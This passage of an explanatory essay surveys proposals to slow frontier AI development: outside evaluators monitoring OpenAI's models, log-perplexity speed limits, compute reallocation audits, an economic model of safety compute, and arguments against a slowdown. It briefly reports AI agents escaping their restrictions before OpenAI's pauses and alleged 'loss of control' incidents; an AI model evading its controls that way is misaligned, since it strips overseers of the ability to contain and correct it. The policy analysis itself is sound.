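OpenAI has given outsiders some ways to watch this process. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get deep access to its models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. The article also reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that there were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and that the company's culture puts growth before safety. No court has tested those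 claims yet, but they are a good reason to want evaluators who don't work for the company.

### Calls for a longer slowdown

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. In the example, one extra year would turn an eight-month shortfall into four months to spare, and two extra years would leave 16 months to spare.

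Anthropic hasn't visibly slowed down since Amodei's call. ETV Bharat points out that he made it while METR was finding that the company's AI development had roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing. Anthropic is therefore consistent in offering to slow down with others but not alone, which means that the call has so far added no time for safety work.

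For companies to slow down together, they need to agree on what to limit. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *log-perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems. Companies would agree on a limit and go below it only after reaching a specific safety milestone.

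A great advantage of the measure is that a company can calculate it before post-training, and so before anyone builds a product from the model. But Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they appeared almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning. A limit on log-perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Scores are also hard to compare when companies divide text into different units. Microsoft could make a direct comparison only because it used the same units as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test text.

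### Moving chips instead of switching them off

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes slowing capabilities research by limiting its share of a company's chips. In an invented example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Each company would log all its computing work, including each job's chip-hours and the model it involved. It would then classify the work as capabilities research or something else and publish the totals.

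This addresses the problem that OpenAI found in August, since moving chips from one capabilities project to another wouldn't change the total. But companies would have strong reasons to disguise capabilities work. Dean and Larsen think basic logging would be unreliable under those conditions, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all computing power, auditors could easily confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but would struggle to confirm that a company had raised its safety share from 6% to 10%.

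The chips for extra safety research could also come from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare this with taking them from capabilities research. If a company takes chips from customers, they get less service now, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it takes chips from capabilities research, safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new capability, but customers wait longer for better models and the world spends longer exposed to the risks at each level of capability. Taking chips from customers does less harm overall if they would gain a lot from the company finishing its most advanced systems sooner. If they would gain little, the company should take chips from capabilities research as well.

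In Gan's main calculation, moving chips from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the chance assumed at full speed. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

These percentages depend on assumptions about how much risk safety research removes, which nobody has measured. The comparison between sources is more useful, because it shows that a company might do much more safety research without falling behind its rivals if it can tolerate disappointing some customers. Gan also finds that companies lose little by committing to a fixed safety share before they know which methods will work, unless the safety research also speeds up capabilities. That finding supports the AI Futures Project's proposal for minimum shares of computing power for customers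 and for safety research that outsiders can see, though less strongly when safety research speeds up capabilities.

### Why some people reject a slowdown

President Trump argues that slowing down would give China a chance to get ahead. His adviser David Sacks agrees, and considers fears of an existential threat exaggerated, InfoCom reports. The argument about China is strong against a slowdown by American companies alone, for the same reason that a single company gains little by pausing when its rivals don't. It is much weaker against an agreement that Chinese developers join and outsiders can verify. It also assumes that the country that builds powerful AI first will be able to control it.

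Sacks's other argument depends on how large the danger is. If AI systems are unlikely to become uncontrollable, a slowdown would delay better medicine, software and research for very little gain in safety. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% could find a year's delay worthwhile, but someone who thinks it is one in a million would not.

Other opponents object more to rules than to caution. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expect AI companies to pace themselves safely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wants them to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. OpenAI's two pauses are some evidence that a company will stop when it finds a serious problem, but both were short and came after agents had escaped their restrictions.

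Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspects that the leading companies' calls for stricter safety could protect their position by letting them write everyone else's rules. The worry is reasonable for procedures that a small company could barely afford. It applies less to a limit on capability, which would stop the leading companies first and let the others catch up. The leaders would still have a lot of influence over where to set the limit and what counts as meeting a safety milestone.

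A joint slowdown may also be illegal. Lawyers have warned that American courts could treat a slowdown agreement between the largest AI companies as a restriction on output, which competition law forbids. Amodei wants the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety. OpenAI has been working on a safety framework with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, doesn't think they need an exemption. If the lawyers are right, each company can pause alone without legal risk, but companies would need the government's permission for a joint pause, which would gain the most time.
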